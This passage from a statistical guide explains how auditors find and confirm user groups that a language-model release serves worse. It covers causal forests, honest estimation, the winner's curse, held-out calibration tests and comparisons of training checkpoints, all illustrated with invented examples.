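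The auditor also has to limit what counts as a group. Otherwise, the people any imperfect model failed would count as a group with a 100% failure rate. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a reasonably simple rule about traits can define, such as "second-language speakers aged 65 and over". With enough data, a gap found in such a group should also appear among new users.

This kind of search finds groups with low success rates. It is harder to find groups that benefited less from a new version, or did worse with it, because each user normally tries only one version.

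### Ranking users by predicted risk

The simplest way to search for unequal gains is to combine all of a user's traits into one number, the predicted chance that the old version will fail that user. This approach comes from the Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) statement, which gives guidance for clinical trials.

The auditor first fits a regression that predicts failure from users' traits, ideally using logs from before the release. Next, the auditor assigns the two versions at random to new users, sorts these users into quarters by predicted risk, and compares success rates within each quarter. With 8,000 users, the results might look like this:

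| Predicted risk of failure | Success, old version | Success, new version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 85% | 93% | +8 points |
| Second quarter | 70% | 80% | +10 points |
| Third quarter | 55% | 62% | +7 points |
| Highest quarter | 30% | 25% | −5 points |
| All users | 60% | 65% | +5 points |

The release helped users on average but hurt those the old version already served worst, with a loss of 1 to 9 points (95% interval). A single test of the interaction between version and predicted risk, with risk kept as a continuous number, shows whether the gains vary with that risk by more than chance would explain.

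*Beyond One-Variable-at-a-Time Subgroup Analyses* (Huber, Beilstein and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with data from 3,010 patients in a trial of alteplase, a clot-dissolving stroke drug. Overall, the drug did not increase the share of patients who were alive and independent six months later (a difference of −1.5 percentage points, with an interval from −4.9 to 1.9). But the effect varied with patients' predicted chance of recovery (p = 0.0003). Alteplase may have helped the half of patients least likely to recover and harmed the quarter most likely to. Splitting patients by age or sex alone showed much less variation, because each group mixed patients with very different chances of recovery.

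Combining traits also gives the test more power. *Predictive approaches to heterogeneous treatment effects* (Rekkas, Paulus and colleagues, 2020) describes simulated trials that were generally too small to detect interactions with single traits but large enough to detect an interaction with risk. This held even when the risk predictions were only moderately accurate.

The method can exaggerate differences if the auditor fits the risk model only to the old-version users in the same experiment. Some of those users had bad results by chance, and the model will partly fit that bad luck and rate people like them as high-risk. The old version then looks worse than it is in the highest-risk quarter, which inflates the gain there, and the reverse happens in the lowest-risk quarter. Fitting the model to logs from before the release avoids this problem because they contain different outcomes. Without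 such logs, the auditor can fit the model to users of both versions and leave out which version each person had. In the simulations that Rekkas and colleagues review, this removed the bias.

As in the earlier comparison of scales, gains in percentage points can also differ between quarters simply because the quarters start from different success rates. The difference still matters to users, but it doesn't mean that the update works differently for people at high risk.

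A more serious weakness is that people with the same risk can respond differently. Suppose the old version failed 40% of older experts and 40% of younger newcomers, and under the new version the experts lose 10 points while the newcomers gain 10. Both groups will fall in the same quarter, and their changes will cancel out. To separate them, the auditor has to search for traits that predict the gain rather than the risk.

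### How a causal tree chooses a split

A causal tree searches for groups nobody named in advance by repeatedly dividing users in two. Athey and Imbens (2015) introduced the method in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*. For each user, the auditor needs the traits X, the randomly assigned version W (1 for new, 0 for old) and the outcome Y. The software tries every way of splitting the users on one trait, calculates the gain on each side, and keeps the split with the highest score. It repeats this within each part until the parts are too small to split. The final parts are called leaves.

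A common score for a split is

share of users on one side × share on the other × (difference in gain)²

Suppose 1,000 users, half on each version, have success rates near 50%, and the tree is choosing among three splits:

| Split | Shares | Gains | Difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 or older | 50% and 50% | 12 and 4 points | 8 points | 0.25 × 64 = 16 |
| First- or second-language speaker | 90% and 10% | 10 and −10 points | 20 points | 0.09 × 400 = 36 |
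| Without or with a screen reader | 98% and 2% | 9 and −31 points | 40 points | 0.0196 × 1,600 = 31 |

The tree splits on language, even though screen-reader users show the largest difference. There are only 20 screen-reader users, so splitting them off would change few people's estimates.

The apparent loss of 10 points among second-language speakers is poor evidence of harm. Even if all users gained equally, chance would give each of these splits a score of 10 on average. With 20 unrelated traits to choose from, the best split would score 36 or more about 70% of the time. The tree picks the split where the gains look most different, so it tends to pick the one that chance has exaggerated most.

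Honest estimation corrects for this. The auditor randomly divides the users into two halves, chooses the splits on one half, and measures the gains on the other. The second half, also 1,000 users, might show gains of 9 points for first-language speakers and 2 for second-language speakers. The difference is now 7 points, with an interval from −14 to 28. This estimate is unbiased because the auditor did not use the second half's outcomes to choose the split.

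Athey and Imbens tested honest estimation on simulated data with between 2 and 20 traits. Without it, 90% intervals from causal trees contained the true effect only 80% to 85% of the time, compared with 89% to 90% with it. Honest estimation is less precise because it uses half the data to build the tree and the other half to estimate effects. Trees that used all 1,000 people for both steps had a mean squared error 7% to 24% lower than honest trees that used 500 for each.

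The honest method also subtracts a penalty from the score for splits that would make the second half's estimates noisy. In the simulations, every leaf had to contain at least 25 people with the treatment and 25 without.

Athey and Imbens say that researchers can use honest trees to report unexpected subgroups without worrying about multiple testing, which is true of the interval for any one leaf. But a tree with many leaves produces many intervals. If an auditor reports only the leaf with the worst result, chance has again probably exaggerated that result, so the leaf is a candidate to test on new users.

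Trees also choose each split without considering later ones. In the table of 3,700 users, splitting by age or by language alone shows no difference, so a tree may not split on either and may never reach the combination that fails. Trees that estimate gains can have the same problem. *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (2025) proves that choosing splits one at a time can leave some estimates very inaccurate. In the worst case, even a hundred times as many users might barely reduce the error, and honest estimation does not solve the problem.

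### From one tree to a forest

A single tree is also unstable, because replacing a few users can change the first split and every group below it. In *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, Wager and Athey (2015) therefore average many trees, each grown on a different random sample of the users, and call the result a causal forest. Athey, Tibshirani and Wager (2016) developed it further in *Generalized Random Forests* and released it as free software called grf.

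The software first subtracts the parts of Y and W that traits can predict. It estimates m(X), the success rate expected for a user with traits X whichever version they get, and e(X), the chance that such a user gets the new version. It makes each user's predictions without using that user's own data. If experienced users succeed 80% of the time and newcomers 40%, a success counts as 1 − 0.8 = +0.2 for an experienced user and +0.6 for a newcomer. Without this step, a leaf where more of the experienced users happened to get the new version would show a gain that the version didn't cause. In a randomized audit, e(X) is the share of users assigned to the new version, usually 0.5.

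Next, the software draws a random sample of users for each tree and divides it in half. It uses one half to choose the splits and the other to estimate the gain in each leaf. Because every tree gets a new sample and a new division, each user's data is eventually used for both purposes, but never in the same tree.

Each tree also considers only a random subset of the traits at each split, so some trees will split on age or language even when neither looks promising. Their next split can then expose a failing combination. This makes a forest better than a single tree at finding groups like the one in the first table, although it may need a lot of data.

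To estimate the gain for a user with traits x, the forest looks at which other users share a leaf with x. User i gets a weight αᵢ(x), which is larger the more often that user falls in the same leaf as x and the fewer people share the leaf. The weights sum to one. The estimated gain is

gain(x) = Σ αᵢ(x) (Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) (Wᵢ − e(Xᵢ)) / Σ αᵢ(x) (Wᵢ − e(Xᵢ))²

where Σ means adding up over all users. This estimates the CATE, the average gain among users with traits x.

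For example, suppose only four users have weight, one quarter each, and m is 0.6 for all of them. Of the two with the new version, one succeeded (+0.4) and the other failed (−0.6), for an average of −0.1. Both users with the old version succeeded, for an average of +0.4. With e at 0.5, the top of the formula is −0.125 and the bottom is 0.25, so the estimated gain is −0.5, a loss of 50 percentage points. This equals the new version's average minus the old version's. A real forest makes the same comparison over hundreds or thousands of users, giving the most similar users the most weight.

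If each user rates several responses, the software must sample users, not individual ratings. Athey and Wager (2019) show how much this matters in *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests*. They analyzed simulated data for 10,391 students in 76 American schools, modeled on a real experiment that tested a program encouraging students to believe that intelligence can grow. When they ignored which school each student attended, the variance of the estimated effects was 5.8 times as large as when they accounted for it, and the effects seemed to differ clearly between students. Those differences disappeared when they checked the forest's estimates on schools it had not used. The forest had mostly fitted the quirks of individual schools, and in an audit it could similarly fit the tastes of a few prolific raters.

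With schools handled correctly, the forest found no significant variation in the program's effect. But a simple test showed that the effect differed by one school trait the researchers had named in advance (p = 0.003). A search spreads its statistical power over many possible patterns, so an auditor with a good hypothesis should also test it directly.

Another option is a penalized regression, like the one described earlier for small groups, with an interaction between the version and each trait. It suits an audit where a few traits each shift the gain by a steady amount, but it will miss combinations of traits that the auditor doesn't include. Rekkas and colleagues describe a comparison using a blood pressure trial, in which such a model predicted patients' benefit in a second trial considerably better than a regression with traditionally selected interactions. They also cite a simulation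 study of 12 methods for choosing interactions, none of which was best in every setting.

Auditors can find worked examples of causal forests in education and medicine. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023), for instance, used one to estimate which students would respond to a nudge to renew their financial aid. Frauen and colleagues argue that language-model developers underuse causal methods in general, although developers often have to predict how a change will affect users.

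### When each user tries both versions

Much of this machinery is needed only because each user tries just one version. Wager and Athey explain that standard machine learning can't be trained directly on Y(1) − Y(0), since one of the two outcomes is always missing. Ihlo and Behr (2026) show in *Splitting the Difference* that the missing outcome also rules out the ordinary splitting rule for regression trees.

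An audit of a language model can often remove this obstacle by showing each user both versions' answers to the same prompt. The auditor then observes the difference for every user:

Dᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

If Y records success or failure, D is 1 when only the new version succeeded, −1 when only the old one did, and 0 otherwise. An ordinary honest regression forest can predict D from traits, and the estimated gain is a weighted average:

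gain(x) = Σ αᵢ(x) Dᵢ

There is no W to model, and a user's general tendency to succeed or fail cancels out of the difference. Wager and Athey prove directly that, under certain conditions, honest regression forests give valid intervals in large samples.

The estimates are also more precise. The margin of error for each leaf is half as wide if the correlation is 0.5, as assumed in the earlier sample-size calculation.

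The same approach works for preferences. The auditor records 1 if the user prefers the new version, 0 if they prefer the old one, and 0.5 for a tie. The forest then estimates the new version's win rate among users with traits x.

In this design, the auditor should randomize which answer appears first, because reading one can change how a user judges the other. For example, a user who has just learned something from the first answer can't say how well they would have learned it from the second. Long conversations are also difficult to compare, since a user's second message depends on the first reply. If users rate answers to several prompts, the auditor should average each person's differences before growing the forest, so that each person counts once.

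### When users choose the version

A causal forest can find differences in gain that don't exist if auditors run it on ordinary logs, where users picked the version themselves.

Suppose two versions are equally good. Enthusiasts succeed 80% of the time with either version and other users 50%, but the log doesn't record who is an enthusiast. Half the users in each age group are enthusiasts. Among younger users, both kinds choose the new version equally often. Among older users, 80% of the enthusiasts choose it and only 20% of the others do. Younger users then succeed 65% of the time with either version, while older users succeed 74% of the time with the new version and 56% with the old one. A causal forest would estimate that the release raised the success rate of older users by 18 points and had no effect on younger users.

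Even a recorded trait can mislead the original causal forest, as a small example from Ihlo and Behr shows. Here it is with users in place of their unnamed samples:

| User | Version | Score | Trait 1 | Trait 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | 0.5 | No | No |
| 2 | New | 0.5 | No | No |
| 3 | Old | 0.5 | No | No |
| 4 | New | 1.5 | Yes | No |
| 5 | Old | 1.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | New | 1.5 | Yes | Yes |

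Each user's score would have been the same with either version, so the true gain is zero. Splitting on trait 1 correctly gives a gain of zero on both sides. Splitting on trait 2 gives an apparent gain of 0.5 for users 1 to 4 and zero for users 5 and 6. Because the tree splits where gains differ, it chooses trait 2 and reports a difference that doesn't exist.

Removing the predictable parts of Y and W greatly reduces this problem when the log records the trait responsible. In simulations from *Generalized Random Forests* where traits affected both who received a treatment and how much it helped, this step cut the mean squared error by more than half. Ihlo and Behr instead propose scoring each split separately for how well it reveals differences in gain and how well it removes bias, so a reader of the tree can tell which purpose the split serves. Neither method can adjust for something the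 log doesn't record, such as the enthusiasm in the first example.

Automatic routing creates the same difficulty. Frauen and colleagues point out that if a system sends harder requests to a larger model, that model can look worse in the logs than it is. They consider it an open question whether the prompt and other recorded context are enough to correct for this. Random assignment makes the correction unnecessary, so an auditor who can run even a small experiment should generally prefer it to a large log.

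### What the splits can't explain

Forest software usually reports variable importance, a measure of how often each trait decided a split. Readers easily take the top-ranked trait to be the reason gains differ.

In the school data, the forest split most often on how strongly a school's students believed, on average, before the program that intelligence is fixed. This trait accounted for 24% of the splits. But when Athey and Wager controlled for the schools' other traits in a regression, the evidence that this one changed the program's effect was weak (p = 0.095), and they concluded that it was "not quite clear" whether it still mattered.

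Related traits are one reason importance is a poor guide to causes. In the earlier example where age was a proxy for chatbot experience, a forest could split on either trait, or on each in different trees. If the auditor never recorded experience, all the importance the two traits might have shared would be assigned to age.

A tree is also more likely to split on a trait with many possible values. It can split first language into two groups in only one way, but it can split age at dozens of points, and each point is another chance to score high by luck. Athey and Imbens compare this to multiple testing and reduce the problem by limiting the number of points a tree can try.

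An auditor can still use the list to decide which traits to study next.

### Groups too rare to find

Searches work worst for small groups. Suppose 200 of 10,000 users (2%) share a combination of traits. A tree grown on half the users will include about 100 of them, with 50 used to choose splits and 50 to estimate gains. If 25 of the users in the estimation half have each version, the estimated gain has a margin of error of 28 points either way. The tree also couldn't divide the group further, because 25 people per version is the minimum that Athey and Imbens used.

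A forest does better than one tree because all 200 people contribute to some of its trees. But even a direct comparison using all 200 has a margin of error of about 14 points, or 7 if everyone tries both versions and their two outcomes have a correlation of 0.5. No search method can reduce this margin without using data from other users.

The tree may also never split the group off. The scoring formula multiplies the two sides' shares of users, which gives 0.0196 for a 2% group and 0.25 for an even split. To get the same score, the small group's gain must therefore differ from everyone else's by about 3.6 times as much as in an even split. The theory behind causal forests also requires each split to leave a minimum share of the users on each side. If that share is 5%, the first split can't isolate a 2% group. When the forest doesn't isolate a group, it estimates the group's gain largely from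 other people, so a serious loss can look like an average gain.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty. Brantner, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) say in *Precision Mental Health* that a single trial is rarely large enough to estimate a CATE reliably. They combined four trials of two antidepressants, using methods that can include causal forests, and found no strong evidence that the drugs' relative effect varied between patients, except possibly with age.

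If an auditor already suspects that a model fails a rare group, the better approach is to oversample that group and test it directly.

### Prompts as traits

What a user asks may predict the gain better than who they are. Since users write the first prompt before they see a response, an auditor can include it among the traits in X. Later prompts don't qualify, because the version can affect them.

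A tree needs traits that several users share, but a prompt is text, and Athey and colleagues describe each user's query and context as effectively unique in their study of chatbot logs. An auditor could turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers that represents its meaning, and let the trees split on those numbers. But the auditor might find that the release hurt users whose 217th number exceeds 0.3, and a developer could learn almost nothing from that about who those users are or what to fix.

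Adding hundreds of traits also weakens the forest's guarantees. Wager and Athey's proof requires the leaves to become narrow along every trait, which takes far more data as traits are added. Even with ten traits, the proof's conditions imply that a hundred times as many users would narrow an interval by only about 3%. Wager and Athey think better guarantees are plausible when only a few traits matter, and forests did well in their simulations. But an auditor with hundreds of text features shouldn't rely on the intervals without further checks.

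A few readable features are usually more useful, such as the prompt's topic, language and length, and whether it asks for code. The auditor should fix this list before looking at the outcomes, since designing features afterward adds many more analysis choices that could produce a false finding.

Including the topic can also hide a group of users, as matching did in the earlier example of immigration forms. If a release gives worse answers on a topic that mainly second-language speakers ask about, the forest will probably split on the topic instead of on language. The developer then learns what to repair but not who was harmed. The auditor can report both by running the search once with the prompt features and once without them.

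## Confirming a group found by search

In this invented example, a release leaves overall success unchanged, but a search of 8,000 users suggests that people aged 65 or over who use chatbots less than once a week do much worse with it. Among the 400 such users in the data, half on each version, success is 12 points lower with the release, with a 95% interval from 2 to 22. The auditor then recruits 600 new users from the same group, and each tries both versions. Their success is 3 points lower with the release, give or take 4.

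Chance can easily explain the drop from 12 to 3. With 400 users, the estimated loss has a standard error of 5 points. If the search had compared 20 separate groups of that size and the release had changed nothing for any of them, the worst group's estimated loss would still average about 9 points, and it would be 12 or more about 15% of the time. A group is more likely to rank worst if chance makes its loss look larger than it is, so the worst group's estimate tends to be exaggerated, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Low power causes a similar exaggeration, but here the auditor selects the most extreme result instead of the significant ones.

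The interval from 2 to 22 is misleading too, because it was calculated as if the auditor had named the group in advance. *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* (2026) shows that if m groups tie for the largest effect, a one-sided 95% limit calculated this way for the winner is correct with probability 0.95 to the power m. With 20 tied groups, that probability is 36%.

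León and Anderson (2026), in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, point out that taking the largest of many estimates introduces bias even if each estimate was unbiased before the comparison. The worst leaf of an honest tree therefore still needs checking. Partial pooling can give a rough forecast of the correction. If the groups' true gains average zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, the formula given earlier shrinks the 12-point loss to about 3 points.

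### Testing the group on new users

The auditor first writes the group's definition as a rule that anyone could apply to a new user, such as "aged 65 or over and uses chatbots less than once a week". "Users with a predicted loss of more than 5 points" is less useful, because nobody could tell who belongs without running the forest. The auditor also fixes the outcome, the prompts, the judge and the scale.

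Next, the auditor runs one interaction test on the confirmation set, which has not been used until this point. Suppose 2,400 other new users also tried both versions and showed no change. In that case, the older, infrequent users lost 3 points more than everyone else (interval from 1 point less to 7 points more, p-value about 0.19). The test has not confirmed the loss, but there could still be one large enough to matter.

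The auditor can use the confirmation set only once. If the result is disappointing and the auditor raises the age limit to 70 and tests again on the same set, that set has become part of the search, and any new finding needs a new confirmation set.

The published result should include both estimates. The 3-point loss is the one to act on. Readers can compare it with the 12-point loss to see how much the search exaggerated, which helps them judge the search's other, unconfirmed findings. Averaging the two would bring back some of the exaggeration, giving a loss of about 4 points if weighted by precision.

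An auditor who can't recruit new users has to set some existing users aside for confirmation before the search. The split should be random and by person, so that all of one person's ratings stay together. Testing on only part of the data greatly reduces power. A test with 80% power on all the data has about 51% on half of it and 37% on a third. But a smaller confirmation set leaves more data for the search, which improves the chance of picking the right group, so an even split is a reasonable default. An auditor who wants to try several search methods needs three parts, one to fit them, one to choose between them and one to test the winner, as the textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) describes.

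New recruits are usually a better choice because the auditor can oversample the suspected group. Half of the original 8,000 users would include only about 200 of the older, infrequent users.

### Did the search find any variation?

A forest predicts different gains for different users even if the release affected everyone equally. *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2017) describes three analyses that check such predictions against the outcomes of users whose data were not used to fit the model. The analyses work with any prediction method.

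The first is a calibration regression. Let S be a held-out user's predicted gain, S̄ the average prediction, W the version the user got, and e the chance of getting the new one:

Y = baseline + β₁(W − e) + β₂(W − e)(S − S̄) + error

The baseline is the outcome predicted from the user's traits, β₁ is the average gain, and β₂ is the slope of the true gains on the predicted ones. Perfect predictions give a slope of 1. If the gain doesn't vary, or varies in ways unrelated to the predictions, the slope is 0. A slope of 0.25 means users whose predicted gains differ by 12 points have true gains that differ by 3 points on average. If every user tries both versions, the auditor can simply regress the difference between each user's two outcomes on S.

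For the second analysis, the auditor sorts the held-out users into fifths by predicted gain and measures the actual gain in each. Here are two possible results with 10,000 held-out users and an average gain of 2 points:

| Fifth, by predicted gain | Average prediction | Measured gain, if no real variation | Measured gain, if real variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −8 | 1 | −5 |
| Second | −2 | 4 | 0 |
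| Middle | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Fourth | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Highest | 12 | 2 | 8 |

Each measured gain has a margin of error of about 4 points. In the third column, the gains differ only by chance, and the calibration slope across the fifths is 0.03. In the last column, the slope is 0.65, so the forest ranked users correctly but exaggerated the differences between them. A report that gave only the average predictions would look the same in both cases. Chernozhukov and colleagues show this danger by simulating a treatment that had no effect on anyone. The forest's predictions still differed widely between the sorted groups, while estimates from held-out data were much closer to the truth.

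The third analysis compares the traits, such as average age, of the fifths of users predicted to be most and least affected. It is the easiest to misread because these traits can differ even when the release affected everyone equally. If the forest has split on age by chance, for example, the lowest fifth may have an average age of 70 and the highest 35. Wager (2024), in *Sequential Validation of Treatment Heterogeneity*, notes that this comparison describes the predictions without testing them, so it belongs after one of the other two analyses has found real variation.

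### Testing the ranking

An auditor who mainly wants to find the worst-affected users needs the forest to rank users correctly, but its predicted effects can be too large or too small. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues, 2021) introduces a test of this ranking. In an audit, the auditor would rank held-out users from the largest predicted loss to the smallest, then calculate how much more the top 20% lost on average than all users did, then the top 40%, and so on. The rank-weighted average treatment effect, or RATE, is a weighted average of these differences over every possible cutoff.

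In the last column of the table, the lowest fifth lost 5 points while users overall gained 2, a difference of 7. The difference is 4.5 points for the bottom two fifths together, 3 for the bottom three, 1.5 for the bottom four and 0 for all users. The average of these five differences, the RATE, is 3.2. The same calculation for the column without real variation gives 0.2, close to its true value of zero. The true RATE is also zero when gains vary but the ranking is unrelated to them.

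The choice of weights affects the power of the test. In simulations by Yadlowsky and colleagues, equal weights worked better when a treatment affected only a tenth of people. Giving more weight to the larger fractions, as the Qini coefficient does, worked better when the treatment affected at least half. An audit looking for a small, badly served group should therefore plan to use equal weights.

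The test doesn't depend on how the auditor produced the ranking, so it can compare a causal forest with a simple risk score. Yadlowsky and colleagues did this with two large trials of intensive blood pressure treatment. They tested five ways of ranking patients in each trial, and if a ranking had to be learned from data, they learned it from the other trial. None of the ten results was significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.13. Earlier analyses of the same trials had reported that the benefit varied between patients. After corresponding with the earlier researchers, Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded that problems in methods or reporting would tend to invalidate some of those findings.

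These results don't prove that every patient benefits equally, since the intervals were wide even with 9,069 patients in one trial and 4,535 in the other. In an advertising dataset with 320,000 people held out, the same test found clear variation.

### Getting more from one dataset

Holding out data for these tests leaves less for the search, so researchers have looked for ways to use each person's data for both. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to: Comments on "Fisher-Schultz Lecture"*, compared several of these methods in a simulation designed by Wager. It had 1,000 people with ten traits, one of which changed the treatment's effect for half of them. They used each method to test whether the effect varied at all.

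| Method | False alarms when nothing varied | Power when the effect varied |
|---|---|---|
| Fit on two thirds, test on one third | 5.1% | 45% |
| Sequential testing | 4.7% | 63% |
| Naive cross-fitting | 8.4% | 81% |

Naive cross-fitting tests a model on each part of the data after fitting it to the rest, then combines the results as if they were independent. The results are dependent because each part also helps fit the models tested on the others. This raises the false alarm rate above the intended 5%, and it was nearly 10% when Wager used five parts. Sequential testing avoids this by fitting a model to the first part and testing it on the second, then fitting a model to the first two and testing it on the third. It recovers about half of the power lost to a single split and keeps the false alarm rate correct.

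With any random split, an auditor can also cheat, perhaps without meaning to, by rerunning the analysis until a split gives a striking result. Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated a researcher who tried five splits and kept the best one. When the effect was the same for everyone, a method that relies on one split showed an average difference of 0.14 standard deviations between the most and least affected halves. Their method repeats the split 100 times and reports the median, which reduced the false difference to 0.03, but the analyst has to double the median p-value.

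Repeated splits work well for testing whether gains vary at all. They are less suited to confirming a particular group, because each split produces a different forest, which may select different people.

### Intervals for every group at once

An auditor can also avoid splitting by making every group's interval wide enough to allow for the search. Cherian and Candès calculate their joint limits, mentioned earlier, by resampling. They draw a new sample from the audited people, with replacement, and recalculate every group's result. They then scale the changes so that small groups don't dominate, and record the largest. They repeat this several hundred times and set the margins by how large that maximum usually is. Because the intervals hold jointly, the auditor can pick the worst group afterward and still trust its interval. The resampling also accounts for overlap between groups, which makes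 the intervals narrower than a Bonferroni correction would.

The guarantee applies to large samples. In simulations that aimed for 90%, all the limits held at once in 81% to 87% of trials with 100 to 400 observations, and in 88% to 91% of trials with 1,600. In one simulation with 400 observations, the limits could certify 43% of the groups that truly met a standard when scaling was used, but only 15% when it wasn't. The calculation takes time, and *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* offers a faster method that doesn't need resampling.

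Whether splitting the data or using simultaneous intervals gives a narrower interval for one group depends on how many groups the search covered. A 95% interval computed on the full data extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Keeping half the data for confirmation widens this to 2.77 of the same standard errors, which is about as wide as simultaneous intervals for nine separate groups. León and Anderson describe a search over two continuous traits, with four cut points each, that produces up to 136 groups. Simultaneous intervals for 136 groups extend at most 3.56 standard errors, or 28% further than the split interval, and less if the groups overlap heavily. For 10,000 groups the limit is 4.56.

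The wider intervals give a result for every group on the list, while a confirmation set tests only the group the search chose. The intervals suit an auditor who wants to clear or flag each of a few dozen groups. When the possible groups are unlimited, Cherian and Candès themselves recommend finding candidates on one part of the data and flagging them on the other. Fresh data also guard against choices the intervals don't account for, such as picking the outcome or the judge after seeing the results.

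If the auditor has only one dataset and a fixed list of groups, León and Anderson's method can correct the estimate for the worst group. It reweights the users at random many times, selects the worst group each time, and measures how much chance made that group look worse. Subtracting the average of these measurements removes most of the exaggeration, but the remaining bias can be about as large as the standard error. The correction is also less complete if a forest generated the list, because it doesn't account for the other groups the forest might have generated. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes three definitions of the winner's curse and argues that no single correction is likely to be best for all of them.

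### The record of predicted effects in medicine

The best evidence on how such searches turn out is *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025), a review of 65 reports that reanalyzed 162 randomized trials. All 65 cited the PATH statement, the guidance behind the method of ranking users by predicted risk. Some reports grouped patients by risk, and others used effect models, such as causal forests, that predict each patient's benefit directly.

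| | Risk models | Effect models |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses | 31 | 41 |
| Claimed that the effect varied | 23 | 31 |
| Claims rated credible | 20 (87%) | 10 (32%) |

The reviewers adapted the ICEMAN questions, leaving out the one about predicting the direction of the difference. They called a claim credible if its overall rating was at least moderate. They also gave a lot of credit to effect models that accurately predicted benefit in patients who were not in the original data.

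The reviewers' ratings of the 31 claims from effect models depended mostly on whether researchers had tested the claim on outside data. The reviewers rated nine of the 10 tested claims credible, but only one of the other 21. Researchers had tried a median of 17 traits per effect model, often with little earlier evidence for them.

The 87% for risk models is less impressive than it looks because the criteria favor them. A risk model tests one trait, the risk score, usually with cut points fixed in advance. In 13 of the 23 claims, the effect varied only in absolute terms, which is much easier to predict correctly, since absolute effects often vary just because patients start at different levels of risk.

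These percentages measure credibility, not how many claims later proved true. Selby and colleagues also warn that researchers may not publish models that fail on outside data, so nine successes out of ten could overstate how often such models succeed. Two of the reviewers helped produce the PATH statement, and the review covers only reports that cited it.

These searches can be unstable. Of two analyses of the same blood thinner trial, one found three traits that seemed to change the treatment's effect, while the other tried four machine learning methods and found none. In another report, the result changed with the random seed. But some findings have replicated. Several trials of oxygen levels for patients on ventilators had found no difference on average. A model built on one trial then predicted, in a second, which patients would do better with lower levels and which with higher ones (interaction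 p = 0.02).

### New users, new prompts and the next model

The medical researchers used three kinds of outside data: another trial, patients from other places or later dates in the same trial, and large groups of patients outside any trial. A language model audit can also use three kinds of replication, and each tests something different.

| What changes | What the test shows | What a failure could mean |
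|---|---|---|
| Users | Whether the result holds for other people in the group | The search picked up chance differences between people |
| Prompts | Whether it holds for other requests | A few unusual prompts produced it |
| Model version | Whether it persists after an update | The developer fixed it, perhaps by accident |

A confirmation set usually tests a finding on new users but not on new prompts. Suppose all the users in the opening example answered the same 40 prompts, and the older group lost 30 points on each of four prompts about pensions and nothing on the other 36. The average loss is 3 points, and testing new users on the same prompts will keep confirming it. An auditor who wrote 40 new prompts, none about pensions, would find no loss. To measure the loss in real use, the auditor needs new prompts that match the mix of topics the group actually asks about. If a tenth of the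 group's requests concern pensions, the 3-point figure is right, and the developer also knows that the problem is in the answers about pensions.

For the test on new prompts, the auditor should count each prompt as one unit, just as each person counts once in the test on new users.

A test on the model's next version is the hardest to interpret. If the loss disappears, the original finding may still have been correct, because an update can change how the model treats a group. For example, the experiment with written biographies tested models from 2024, and a different result on a current model would not show that its finding about Claude 3 Opus was wrong. If the loss persists through several updates, the developer has more reason to look for a lasting cause.

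None of these tests will catch a flaw that the old and new data share, such as a biased judge model. At least one replication should therefore measure the outcome differently, for example with human ratings.

Changing one thing at a time makes a failed replication easier to explain, but developers withdraw old model versions, so the auditor may have to work quickly. Saved responses are enough for a later test on new users, but a test on new prompts requires the model itself. An auditor who expects to lose access should therefore collect both versions' responses to a large reserve of prompts and leave the responses unrated until the group's definition is fixed.

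## Finding whether preference training caused the gap

Suppose an auditor has confirmed that a model's success rate is 14 points lower for second-language speakers than for first-language speakers. Preference training is only one possible cause. The pretraining text may contain little second-language writing. The examples used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to follow instructions by imitating example answers, may all respond to fluent prompts. Most of the raters may have been native speakers, the reward model may give inaccurate scores when phrasing is unusual, or safety training may have made the model respond more cautiously to such phrasing.

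### Measuring the gap at every stage

The most direct way to separate these causes is to test a copy of the model saved after each training stage, called a checkpoint. In this invented example, 1,000 people from each group supply one prompt each, and the auditor gives every prompt to all four checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | First-language success | Second-language success | Gap | Change in gap (95% interval) |
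|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 34% | 6 points | |
| After SFT | 62% | 49% | 13 points | +7 (3 to 11) |
| After DPO | 71% | 57% | 14 points | +1 (−3 to 5) |
| After reinforcement learning | 74% | 60% | 14 points | 0 (−4 to 4) |

Nearly half the gap existed before any tuning, and SFT added most of the rest. The two groups gained about equally from DPO, though an auditor who saw only the last row might blame DPO for the gap.

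The last column shows the test that matters, an interaction test with training stage in place of model version. Using the same prompts at every stage makes the test more precise. The intervals assume a correlation of 0.5 between a user's outcomes at neighboring stages. DPO could still have widened the gap by up to 5 points, so this result doesn't rule it out as a cause.

The first step, from base model to SFT, is the hardest to measure because a base model continues text and may not answer at all. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which traced how language models come to give the same one-word answers, warns that part of the change in this step is the model learning to answer. An auditor can reduce the problem by putting a few worked examples before each prompt, or by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to right and wrong answers.

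A stage's effect can also depend on the stages before it. Some open models have branches that skip earlier stages, which helps separate their effects. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, including six trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) instead used earlier-stage training data balanced between two groups, so the final stage usually started from a model with no strong preference for either.

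### What stage comparisons have found

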